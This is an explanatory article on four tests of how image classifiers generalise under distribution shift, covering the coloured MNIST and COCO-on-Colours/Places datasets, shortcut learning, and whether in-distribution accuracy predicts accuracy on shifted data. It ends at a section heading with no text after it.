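# Four tests of generalisation under distribution shift: in-distribution, non-systematic shift, systematic shift and semantic anomaly

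## Object, background and the four tests

The four tests of generalisation under distribution shift examine whether an image classifier relies on the object itself or on its usual background when it names the object in a picture. The experimenter gives a trained classifier new images that combine objects and backgrounds in four ways. In the in-distribution test, objects appear on backgrounds in the same proportions as in training. In the non-systematic shift test, known objects appear on backgrounds that never occur in training. In the systematic shift test, known objects appear on a background typical of a different class. In the semantic anomaly test, the background is familiar, but the object belongs to a class absent from training.

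Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues set out the four tests side by side in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2021). They wanted to compare training methods meant to stop a neural network from relying on backgrounds. An ordinary test score is little use for that comparison, because a network that relies on backgrounds can still score high. They also objected that earlier comparisons had mostly used image collections without specifying how the test images differed from the training images. For their own comparison, they built three artificial collections in which they controlled every pairing of object and background.

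A rule such as "red means 3" is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

### A classifier and its data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the digits 0 to 9. Ahmed and colleagues coloured the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by choosing a colour for each digit and using it for 80% of that digit's training images. Most 3s are red, for instance, and most 8s are blue. The remaining 20% come in ten other colours, which all the digits share. A digit's chosen colour is its biasing colour. Images in their digit's biasing colour, such as red 3s, form the majority group, and images in the shared colours form the minority group.

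The classifier learns its rule from the training set, a collection of labelled images. The test set is a separate collection used to measure how well the rule works on new images. The classifiers in these experiments are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights to minimise the average error on the training set, with nothing added to discourage the use of colour.

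For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the network gives "3" a probability of 0.97, its confidence is 0.97, whether or not the image shows a 3.

A distribution assigns a probability to each kind of image, and its support is the set of values with nonzero probability. In the digit training set, the support of the colours contains nineteen colours, nine biasing and ten shared. There are nine biasing colours because the training set excludes zeros. Any other colour lies outside the support. A distribution shift occurs when the test images come from a different distribution than the training images.

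### Semantic and non-semantic factors

Ahmed and colleagues treat an image x as a composition of two factors:

x = C(hs, hn)

The semantic factor, hs, is whatever in the image makes the label correct. The non-semantic factor, hn, is whatever accompanies the object without making the label correct, and C is the process that combines them. For the digits, hs is the shape, hn is the colour, and C colours the shape in. For the other two collections, C pastes a cut-out object onto a plain colour or a photographed scene. The term "background" is therefore slightly loose for the digits, because the colour is on the digit rather than behind it.

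In an unbiased dataset, the class of an image gives no information about its background, so p(hn given y) = p(hn), where y is the class. A dataset is biased when these two probabilities differ. In the digit dataset, the probability of red is 0.8 among the 3s. Over the whole training set, it is 0.8 divided by nine, or about 0.09, if every digit is equally frequent. Red also determines the class in the training set, because every red image there is a 3.

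The paper assumes that hn is independent of y in reality, so any dependence between them comes from how the dataset was assembled. This is plainly right for ink colours, but it is a simplification for photographs, because boats do spend most of their time near water. The tests need only the weaker assumption that a boat on dry land is still a boat.

What counts as semantic depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, give the example of a bed in the middle of a kitchen. If the task is to classify scenes, the picture is an anomaly, because the arrangement of furniture helps determine the correct label. If the task is to recognise objects, the label depends on the bed, and a model should still recognise it in a kitchen. Ahmed and Courville argue that asking an object recogniser to be less sure of the bed because of its odd location is asking for a biased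 model. Similarly, if the task with the digits were to name the ink, colour would be the semantic factor and shape the non-semantic one, and a network that ignored shape would be doing what its users wanted. In the 2021 paper, the task is always object recognition, and the semantic features are those that people would agree contribute to how they label the object.

### The four sampling rules

With the two factors separated, each test is a rule for choosing hs and hn. In the table, y is the object's true class and y′ is a class picked at random from the others. The sign ∼ means "comes from this distribution", and ≁ means "comes from outside this distribution's support".

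| Test | Object | Background | Among the digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | hs ∼ p(hs given y) | hn ∼ p(hn given y) | a 3, red four times in five | accuracy |
| Non-systematic shift | hs ∼ p(hs given y) | hn ≁ p(hn) | a 3 in a colour absent from training | accuracy |
| Systematic shift | hs ∼ p(hs given y) | hn ∼ p(hn given y′), with y′ ≠ y | a blue 3 | accuracy |
| Semantic anomaly | hs ≁ p(hs) | hn ∼ p(hn) | a red 0 | falling confidence |

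Accuracy is the share of images for which the network's answer ŷ is the true class. The paper's formula is E[1{ŷ(C(hs, hn)) = y}], where 1{·} is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over the test images.

Accuracy has no meaning for the red 0, because the network can only answer with one of the nine digits from its training, and all nine are wrong. Its confidence, however, should drop. Ahmed and colleagues use the score from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. They rank the test images by the network's confidence, lowest first, and compute the average precision, which is high when the unknown digits come ahead of the known ones. Only the ranking counts, so a network can be far too confident about every image and still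 score well, provided it is less confident about the zeros than about the rest.

The digit images in two of the tests have a narrower range of colours than the formulas allow. Read literally, p(hn given y′) would give a 3 one of the ten shared colours a fifth of the time, and p(hn) would also give some of the zeros a shared colour. The images in both tests use only biasing colours. This makes the tests harder for a network that relies on colour, because every image has a colour that belonged to one particular digit in training, and in the systematic test that digit is always the wrong one.

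The word "systematic" comes from an older discussion in cognitive science and linguistics about recombining known parts, including recombinations within the semantic factor. Ahmed and colleagues study only recombinations of an object with a background.

### Why training can favour the background

If every chair in a training set is red, redness is a good rule for identifying chairs, and Ahmed and colleagues concede that it is reasonable for a network to use it. By Occam's razor, the simplest rule that fits is preferable, and redness is simpler to detect than an arrangement of back and legs. If most but not all of the chairs are red, and all of them have backs and legs, then shape identifies more chairs than redness does, which is a reason to give redness less weight. Ahmed and colleagues call the shape a persistent correlation and the colour a non-persistent one. They assume that semantic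 features are generally more persistent in real data, and the case for wanting a network to use those features depends on that assumption.

Standard training need not lead to the same conclusion. It lowers the average error, and a rule based only on colour classifies at least four in five of the digit images correctly. The network can remove the remaining error, which comes from the minority group, by learning shapes. But it can use shape only for the ten shared colours and still treat red as proof of a 3, because the training set contains no red 8s. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that training provides no signal to disregard the biasing colours unless the minority group contains them on other digits.

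The order in which networks learn things adds to the problem. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of images. Earlier research, which *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) summarises, indicates that networks trained this way fit simple functions first and add complexity only as far as the data require. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses variance to explain why networks learn colour early on a two-class version of the coloured digits. Colour accounts for more of the variation between images than the digits do, and networks learn the features with the greatest variance early.

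Ahmed and colleagues rely here on *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which defines a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. Telling white swans from bears by colour takes roughly one straight cut and goes wrong only on polar bears, while telling them apart by shape takes a complicated boundary but is almost never wrong. To see which kind of feature networks use, Shah and colleagues stacked a digit on top of a photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. They then scrambled one half at a time across the test images and found that their trained networks depended entirely on the digit. The networks also remained confident when the two halves contradicted each other, which is a problem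 for any test that relies on a fall in confidence.

Networks may not have to rely so completely on one feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same stacked images and reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that their findings extend beyond the datasets they had designed.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that something similar happens in a small two-layer network. Each input is a long string of +1s and −1s. The true label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they agree, so neither entry is informative alone. The third entry is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and contradicts it in the rest (the minority group). During training, the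 weights on the third entry grow first, and exponentially fast. Once they are large, the network classifies the majority group correctly by a wide margin, so those examples contribute little further error and learning slows down before the network has learned the true rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

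The coloured digits differ from this model in two ways. First, their minority group is a constant 20%, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a constant λ. That evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut. Second, minority examples in the model contradict the shortcut, as a red 8 would, whereas the minority colours among the digits are uninformative, so training on the digits does less to discourage the shortcut.

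Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They model learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits it takes to write the rule down, and a running cost D(p) for every example, which is higher the worse the rule predicts. With N examples the total is L(p) + N × D(p). Shape costs more to write down than colour and, where colour has exceptions, predicts better, so it becomes the cheaper rule once

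N > (L(shape) − L(colour)) / (D(colour) − D(shape)).

The more reliable the colour, the smaller the denominator and the more images it takes before the network relies on shape. But if some intricate feature of the background still improves prediction a little after the network has learned the shapes, a large enough N will lead the network to learn that feature too, and the network will again depend on something that may be missing from the next set of images.

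## Building the test sets, and what in-distribution accuracy shows

Ahmed and colleagues built three datasets of increasing visual complexity, from coloured digits to cut-out objects on photographed scenes. All three use the same 80/20 split as the coloured digits, and each leaves one class out of training to serve as the anomaly, such as the zeros in the digit set. Ahmed and colleagues also published the programs that generate the images, so other researchers can make new datasets in the same way.

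### Coloured MNIST

Each digit's biasing colour is a fixed RGB code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255. It is red (255, 0, 0) for 3s, bright green (0, 255, 0) for 5s and dark green (0, 100, 0) for 1s.

Before colouring a digit, Ahmed and colleagues binarise it, turning every pixel fully on or fully off. The strokes in MNIST fade through shades of grey at the edges, and colouring those greys would produce darker versions of the chosen colour. A pixel at 40% brightness in a bright green 5, for example, would have the RGB code (0, 102, 0), which is almost exactly the dark green of the 1s.

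The ten colours of the minority group come next, and each must be at least 50 units from every biasing colour, measured as the Euclidean distance between their RGB values. This gap keeps the bias as strong as the experimenters intended. If one of the shared colours were nearly red, the training set would contain nearly red 5s and 8s, and the network would learn from them that red does not always mean a 3.

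The non-systematic test uses ten further colours, and a validation set uses another ten. Researchers use a validation set to choose training settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and separate colours prevent them from fitting those settings to the test colours. Each new colour is at least 50 units from every other colour in the dataset, so that none is almost identical to a training colour. Fifty units is still a modest gap, about a ninth of the distance from black to white. The dark red (205, 0, 0) is exactly 50 units from the red of the 3s, and a network could easily treat the two alike.

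Ahmed and colleagues build the three accuracy tests by colouring the MNIST test digits in three different ways. The shapes in all three tests come from the same pool, so a large difference between the scores must come from the colours.

### COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places

The objects in the other two datasets come from COCO, a collection of photographs with outlines around the objects, which make it possible to cut an object out and paste it onto a new background. The nine known classes are boat, airplane, truck, dog, zebra, horse, bird, train and bus, and motorcycle is the held-out class. If a photograph shows several objects of the same class, Ahmed and colleagues take the largest. They also discard any photograph in which the object covers fewer than 10,000 pixels, because a small object would lose most of its shape in the finished images, which measure only 64 by 64 pixels.

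Each class has 800 training images, 640 with the biasing background and 160 without it. The validation and test sets have 100 images per class, so one test image changes accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

COCO-on-Colours puts these objects on plain backgrounds in the colours from the digit experiment. Of the three datasets, it has the greatest contrast between an easy background and a difficult object. A flat colour is the same in every image, while the dogs differ in breed, pose and viewing angle, and the network has only 800 of them to learn from.

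COCO-on-Places replaces the colours with scenes from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by location type. Most boats appear on beaches, most airplanes in canyons, most zebras in sandy deserts and most buses in ball pits. The minority group has kasbahs, lighthouses, pagodas and rock arches, which are not tied to any one class. Oast houses, orchards and viaducts are used for validation, and water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens for the non-systematic test. As with the colours, each type of scene has only one use. Ahmed and colleagues chose scenes with an obvious and distinct colour or texture, so that a network could learn them as a shortcut even though photographs of the same type of scene differ. Every training and test image is made by pasting an object onto a scene, so pasting artefacts are not limited to the shifted tests.

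### The earlier Colored MNIST

Many researchers had already used a different coloured version of MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test their own training method. It has only two classes and two colours, and the association between class and colour reverses at test time.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the full procedure. Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped. Each image's colour depends on its label after this step, but disagrees with that label in 20% of images in one training set, 10% in a second training set, and 90% in the test set.

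Shape therefore matches the label 75% of the time in every set, while colour matches it 85% of the time across the two equally sized training sets and 10% of the time in the test set. When shape and colour point to different labels in training, colour is more likely to be right, because odds of 85 to 15 outweigh odds of 75 to 25. The most accurate rule for the pooled training data therefore gives the same answer as colour for every image. Arjovsky and colleagues found that models trained in the standard way scored below chance on the test set, and they gave 75% as the highest accuracy that a model that ignores colour could reach.

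A low score on this test shows that the network relied on colour, but not that it failed to learn a better rule, because no rule fit the training data better than colour. In the 2021 digits, shape identifies every image correctly and colour only about four in five, so a network that relies on colour has failed to learn the more accurate rule.

This is partly why Ahmed and colleagues left the labels intact. They point out that the minority images in the earlier dataset have the opposite class's colour, which directly contradicts the colour rule and makes the bias less of a problem for standard training. The failure appeared only because labels were corrupted often enough to force the network to rely on colour. They think a good test bed should expose the failure without altering the true labels, and that conclusions are more likely to carry over to real data if the artificial bias resembles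 a real one.

### In-distribution scores

The in-distribution test keeps the training proportions, so 80% of its images belong to the majority group and the score is a weighted average:

in-distribution accuracy = 0.8 × (majority accuracy) + 0.2 × (minority accuracy)

Ahmed and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on the digits and a much deeper Wide ResNet variant on the two COCO datasets. They chose the networks and settings to match how practitioners usually train for in-distribution performance. The table gives the average accuracy of standard training over five runs, with the spread between runs. The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from the formula above and assumes that the network classifies the whole majority group correctly.

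| Dataset | In-distribution accuracy | Lowest minority accuracy compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 99.60% ± 0.02 | 98.0% |
| COCO-on-Colours | 90.57% ± 1.28 | 52.9% |
| COCO-on-Places | 81.06% ± 1.01 | 5.3% |

For COCO-on-Colours, the calculation is (0.9057 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5285. A network that gets nine images in ten right overall may therefore be wrong on almost half of the objects that lack their usual colour. It may also do much better on those objects, because some of its errors could be in the majority group, and the overall score does not show how many are.

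It helps to compare these scores with those of a classifier that uses only colour. Ahmed and colleagues do not work out its scores, but they follow from the recipe if the nine classes are equally frequent. In distribution, the colour-only classifier gets the whole majority group right and has to guess among nine classes for the minority group:

0.8 + 0.2/9 = 0.822, or 82.2%

On colours that never occur in training, the classifier scores 1/9, or 11.1%, which is chance accuracy. On swapped colours it scores 0%, because every image has the biasing colour of another class and the classifier predicts that class.

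A classifier that recognised scenes perfectly and ignored the objects would score 82.2% on the in-distribution COCO-on-Places test, slightly more than the trained network's 81.06%. The in-distribution score alone is therefore no evidence that the network recognises any objects. Its 45.25% score on a separate test, with scenes it has never seen, shows that it does recognise some.

The digit network's 99.60% is far above the yardstick, which proves that the network can read shapes in the shared colours, but not that it reads them in the biasing colours. A network that read shapes perfectly in the shared colours but relied only on colour in the biasing colours would score 100% in distribution and 0% on swapped colours.

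*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses hair colour to illustrate two kinds of dependence that an in-distribution test fails to reveal. In the example for the non-systematic test, everyone in the training images has black hair, so hair colour carries no information about the label. A network may still come to depend on it, and its confidence may drop when the hair is grey. In the example for the systematic test, hair colour is associated with gender in training and the association is reversed in the test images, so the network's answers reverse too.

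### Does in-distribution accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

In-distribution accuracy might still be useful for ranking networks, even if it does not show what each one relies on. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) presented strong evidence that it is useful in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on images from a different source. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

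The points fell close to a straight line in most cases. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a later imitation of that dataset, CIFAR-10.2, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (an R² of 0.997). For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on its imitation, ImageNet-V2, R² was 0.996. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of data moved it along the same line. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted test than on the ordinary one, but models that did better on the ordinary test also did better on the shifted test.

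Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions even then. Its task is to detect tumours in tissue samples, and its shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

Some simple algebra, which is not taken from these papers, shows why the line can hold for one shift and fail for another. Suppose that a network going by the object is right a share a of the time. When it meets a biasing background, it names the class that goes with that background a share q of the time and goes by the object otherwise. On minority backgrounds it always goes by the object. Then, for the 80/20 datasets:

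in-distribution accuracy = a + 0.8 × q × (1 − a)

systematic-shift accuracy = (1 − q) × a

| Skill with objects (a) | Use of background (q) | In-distribution | Systematic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 94% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 82% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 94% | 0% |

Both accuracies rise together when networks differ only in their skill with objects, as in the first two rows, but one rises while the other falls when they differ only in their use of the background, as in the last three. As long as a network recognises objects imperfectly, using the background improves its in-distribution score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reports a similar incentive in regression models. With regularisation strength held fixed, when misleading features were easier to learn, the models relied on them more and had a lower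 in-distribution test loss. Ahmed and colleagues also expected that better performance under shift might mean losing some in-distribution accuracy, and thought this trade-off often worthwhile in applications such as self-driving cars.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) describe the same possibility with two classes that exchange backgrounds between training and testing. They then looked for falling trends in real data, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their training, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for one to ten passes through the data. In almost every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, so they also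 trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed the layers to depend on different features. These covered a wider range of accuracy, and the falling trend became obvious.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no such trends because of the models they chose. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band instead of falling trends. They found inverse relations in four of five further datasets, including waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. On waterbirds, the trade-off appeared both between training methods and between stages of a single training run, which is a reason not to choose models by in-distribution accuracy alone.

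Factors other than a reversed background can also make the correlation negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect, because they overshadow the more complex features that determine the label. An inverse relation is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that the background is the cause.

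### Benchmarks that cannot reveal the problem

Many benchmarks show accuracy on the line, which is odd if networks often rely on backgrounds. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions that a distribution shift must meet to reveal reliance on a misleading feature, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line therefore does not meet them. It can measure how well a model copes with a new source of images, but it does not penalise a model for using the misleading feature.

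Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. In one dataset, many patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to use the tube as a cue. A test set from another hospital would not reveal this if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes. It would need to include untreated patients, who have a collapsed lung but no tube.

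Salaudeen and colleagues examined the datasets in two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of artificial images, had already made a similar complaint about the satellite images in WILDS. It notes that the proportions of labels differ between African and non-African regions, but that the test images are several years newer and do not reverse this association. To build better benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that break an association naturally, such as a pandemic.

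A benchmark is unsuitable for testing background reliance if its results show the line. It may still be unsuitable if they don't, since noise or an unusual selection of models can also break the line.

Some existing benchmarks may contain suitable images that average accuracy hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which shifted images each of several hundred to several thousand models classified correctly. Their OODSelect program then searched for a subset of images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They chose the subset with one group of models and checked it with another to guard against chance patterns.

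In wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all the shifted images but −0.77 over a subset of 1,000, about a sixth of them. Images outside the subset looked like the training images, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures. For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of them. In PACS, where models are trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

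The search favours subsets with negative correlations, but two comparisons suggest that the results are more than a by-product of this selection. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The method does not identify the feature that misled the models. For instance, the selected X-rays included more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, but this does not establish what the better-scoring models got wrong in those images.

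## Non-systematic shift: known objects on backgrounds never seen in training

In the non-systematic shift test, the network classifies objects from the nine known classes on backgrounds that never occur in the training set. For example, if no training digit was orange, an orange 3 belongs in this test. A rule learned in training, such as "red means 3", doesn't apply to a new colour. Ahmed and colleagues also assigned the new colours at random, so colour doesn't predict the digit within the test set either.

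These networks learned only from the training set, so it is easy to check whether they have seen a colour by comparing it with the nineteen training colours. For the two COCO datasets, Ahmed and colleagues also cropped the training images at random and mirrored them, but these operations don't change background colours, whereas random changes of hue would have. It is much harder to check which colours a network has seen if it has already learned from millions of web images.

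### How far accuracy falls

The table gives the average accuracy of standard training over five runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the lowest minority accuracy compatible with the in-distribution score (calculated in the previous section) minus the non-systematic score.

| Dataset | In-distribution | Non-systematic shift | Smallest possible fall from minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
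| Coloured MNIST | 99.60% | 53.26% ± 1.89 | 44.7 points |
| COCO-on-Colours | 90.57% | 26.81% ± 4.93 | 26.0 points |
| COCO-on-Places | 81.06% | 45.25% ± 0.96 | none guaranteed |

All three networks do better than the 11.1% of a classifier that uses only the background, so they recognise some objects without a familiar background.

Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the background as a clue to the class. In distribution, the background gives away the class in four images out of five, so accuracy would drop without this clue even if the network handled new backgrounds perfectly. The minority group is a fairer comparison because its backgrounds are familiar but don't indicate the class. The digit network correctly classifies at least 98.0% of digits in the ten shared colours, but only 53.26% in ten new colours. Neither set of colours is informative, so this gap must come from the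 colours being new. For COCO-on-Places, the lowest possible minority accuracy is too low to support the same conclusion.

A new colour could cause errors in at least two ways. The network may have learned to detect strokes only in the colours it was trained on, so that an orange 5 is hard to read and the wrong answer could be any digit. Or it may treat orange as a kind of red and answer "3". Accuracy counts both errors alike, so a fall in accuracy shows that the network needed a familiar background, but not that the new background misled it towards a particular class. Tallying the wrong answers for each colour would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the network classified most orange digits as 3s, that would suggest it was treating orange as red.

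The two COCO datasets use the same object classes and network design, but COCO-on-Colours has the higher score in distribution and the lower score on new backgrounds. This may be because a flat colour is easier to rely on than a type of scene, or because the new colours differ more from those in training than the new scenes do. Scores on COCO-on-Colours also vary much more between runs on new backgrounds (±4.93) than in distribution (±1.28), perhaps because the training data doesn't determine how a network should respond to a new colour.

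New backgrounds hurt performance much less if the background did not predict the class in training. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (Xu and Jaakkola, 2021) uses two artificial datasets, each with three factors: the object, a factor associated with the label in training, and a "dummy" factor with no such association. In the ten-class coloured digits dataset, ink colour is the associated factor and background colour is the dummy. In SceneCOCO, which pastes COCO objects onto Places scenes as Ahmed and colleagues did, the scene is the associated factor and the object's colour is the dummy.

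When only the dummy factor changed between training and testing, networks with standard training scored 98.0% on the digits and 64.3% on SceneCOCO. Networks trained on images from the test distribution scored 98.3% and 66.9%, only 0.3 and 2.6 points higher. Ahmed and colleagues' results showed a fall of at least 44.7 points. The comparison is rough, because Xu and Jaakkola drew the dummy colours at random and some test colours may resemble training colours. Still, the difference suggests that networks become sensitive to new colours largely because colour predicted the label in training.

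### Hard cases for the definition

The red (254, 0, 0) occurs in no training image, so it is strictly outside the support, but it is almost identical to (255, 0, 0), the red paired with 3s in training. A network that recognises a 3 in this red has therefore hardly coped with a new background. The 50-unit rule excludes this case, but it makes "unseen" depend on how one measures distance. If the rule measured hue instead, the dark red (205, 0, 0) would count as a training colour, because it has the same hue as the red of the 3s.

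Distance also does not measure direction. The orange (255, 107, 0) is more than 100 units from both the red of the 3s and the gold of the 4s, but it lies on the straight line between them. A network might treat it as new, as a red or as a gold.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, created gaps of this kind in tables of numerical data. They removed a connected region from the interior of each dataset, trained on everything around it and tested on the missing part. They chose the region with an evolutionary search for places where a simple model, usually one that predicts from the nearest training examples, did badly when trained on the remaining data. This avoids listing which values are familiar, but it makes novelty depend on what one model predicts badly. A region might also be hard to predict because its data are noisy.

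None of the new scenes in COCO-on-Places belongs to a training category, but their textures can look partly familiar. The raked gravel of a zen garden can resemble the sandy desert behind most of the zebras, and a waterfall may be surrounded by canyon walls or broadleaf trees, the usual backgrounds of airplanes and trains. If a network mistakes gravel for desert sand, the background helps it recognise zebras but misleads it about everything else, and the test becomes partly a test of systematic shift.

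A plain grey background removes the scene, but it is not neutral, because how unusual it is depends on the training data. It is just another flat colour for a network trained on COCO-on-Colours, but very unusual for one trained on COCO-on-Places, where every training image has a photograph behind the object. A low score on grey would not prove that the COCO-on-Places network cannot recognise the objects on other backgrounds.

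A beach at dusk is the reverse of the zen garden, because its category is familiar but its colours may not be. The usual association between boats and beaches may still help a model recognise a boat in front of it, so the score could fall anywhere between the in-distribution and non-systematic results. The case is clearer if the experimenter splits the background into two factors, scene and lighting, where the scene is familiar and the lighting is new.

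In all of these cases, whether a background counts as unseen depends on how finely it is described. Nearly every test photograph is new when described pixel by pixel, even in the in-distribution test, but almost none are new when described only as "outdoors". Ahmed and colleagues used RGB distance for colours and scene categories for photographs, so their results apply to backgrounds that are unseen by those measures.

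### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed a way to measure how much of a distribution shift comes from new features and how much from changed associations. Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, y the label and z a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour. They divide the values of z into two sets. S contains the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T contains those that occur in both. Then:

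diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, taken over S

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) × q(z)) × Σ |p(y given z) − q(y given z)| dz, taken over T, with the sum Σ over all labels y

Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

The paper does not apply these measures to Ahmed and colleagues' digits, but the calculation is short if colour is the only feature and the nine digits are equally frequent. Sums then replace the integrals.

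| Test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Non-systematic shift | 1 | 0 |
| Systematic shift | 0.1 | 0.89 |

In the non-systematic test, no colour occurs in both distributions. The training colours have a total probability of 1 in training and 0 in the test, and the reverse is true of the new colours, so the diversity shift is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. The correlation shift is 0 because there are no shared colours whose association with the digits could change.

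In the systematic test, every digit has the biasing colour of another digit. The ten minority colours, which make up 20% of the training images, disappear, and this gives a diversity shift of ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Each of the nine biasing colours has a probability of 0.8/9 in training and 1/9 in the test. In training, a red digit is certain to be a 3. In the test, it is never a 3 and is equally likely to be any of the other eight digits, so the differences add up to 1 + 8 × 1/8 = 2. The correlation shift is therefore

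½ × 9 × √(0.8/9 × 1/9) × 2 = √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

The systematic test shows a small diversity shift because the minority colours differ from the biasing ones and are missing from the test, not because the test contains anything new. If the minority images had used the other digits' biasing colours, the two values would be 0 and 0.8.

This scheme does not cover the semantic anomaly test, because Ye and colleagues assume that each label is as common in testing as in training, and the zeros are absent from training.

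The diversity measure can also halve after a tiny change to the test set. It is 1 when every test digit has a new colour. If 99% have new colours and 1% are coloured exactly as in training, all the training colours occur in both distributions and drop out of S, which leaves ½ × 0.99, or about 0.5. A value of 1 therefore does not mean twice as much novelty as 0.5. The measure also does not reflect how different the new colours are, so a test set in barely altered reds and greens would still score 1.

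For photographs, nobody has a complete list of features. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell training images from test images, giving it each image together with its label. To do this well, the network must learn features that are more common in one set or that occur with different labels in the two sets. They then estimate how often each combination of these features occurs in each set, and assign a combination to S if the product of its two estimates is close to zero.

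They checked the method on a two-colour version of MNIST. In training, they set the association between colour and label at 0.1, and in the test they lowered it in steps from 0.9 to 0.1. If these numbers are the probabilities of one of the two colour-label pairings, the exact correlation shifts are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, in the right order but slightly too low. When they turned the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the correlation shift stayed at 0.00.

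For the blue digits, the diversity shift depends heavily on how "close to zero" is interpreted. Ye and colleagues drew the amount of blue from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, centred on no blue in training and on full blue in the test. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every amount of blue is possible in both sets. Read literally, the definition therefore leaves S empty and gives a diversity shift of 0 for an obvious change. The correlation shift would also be almost 0, because the two curves barely overlap. The estimate of 0.93 is sensible only because the method treats extremely unlikely values as absent.

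### Other ways to divide up distribution shifts

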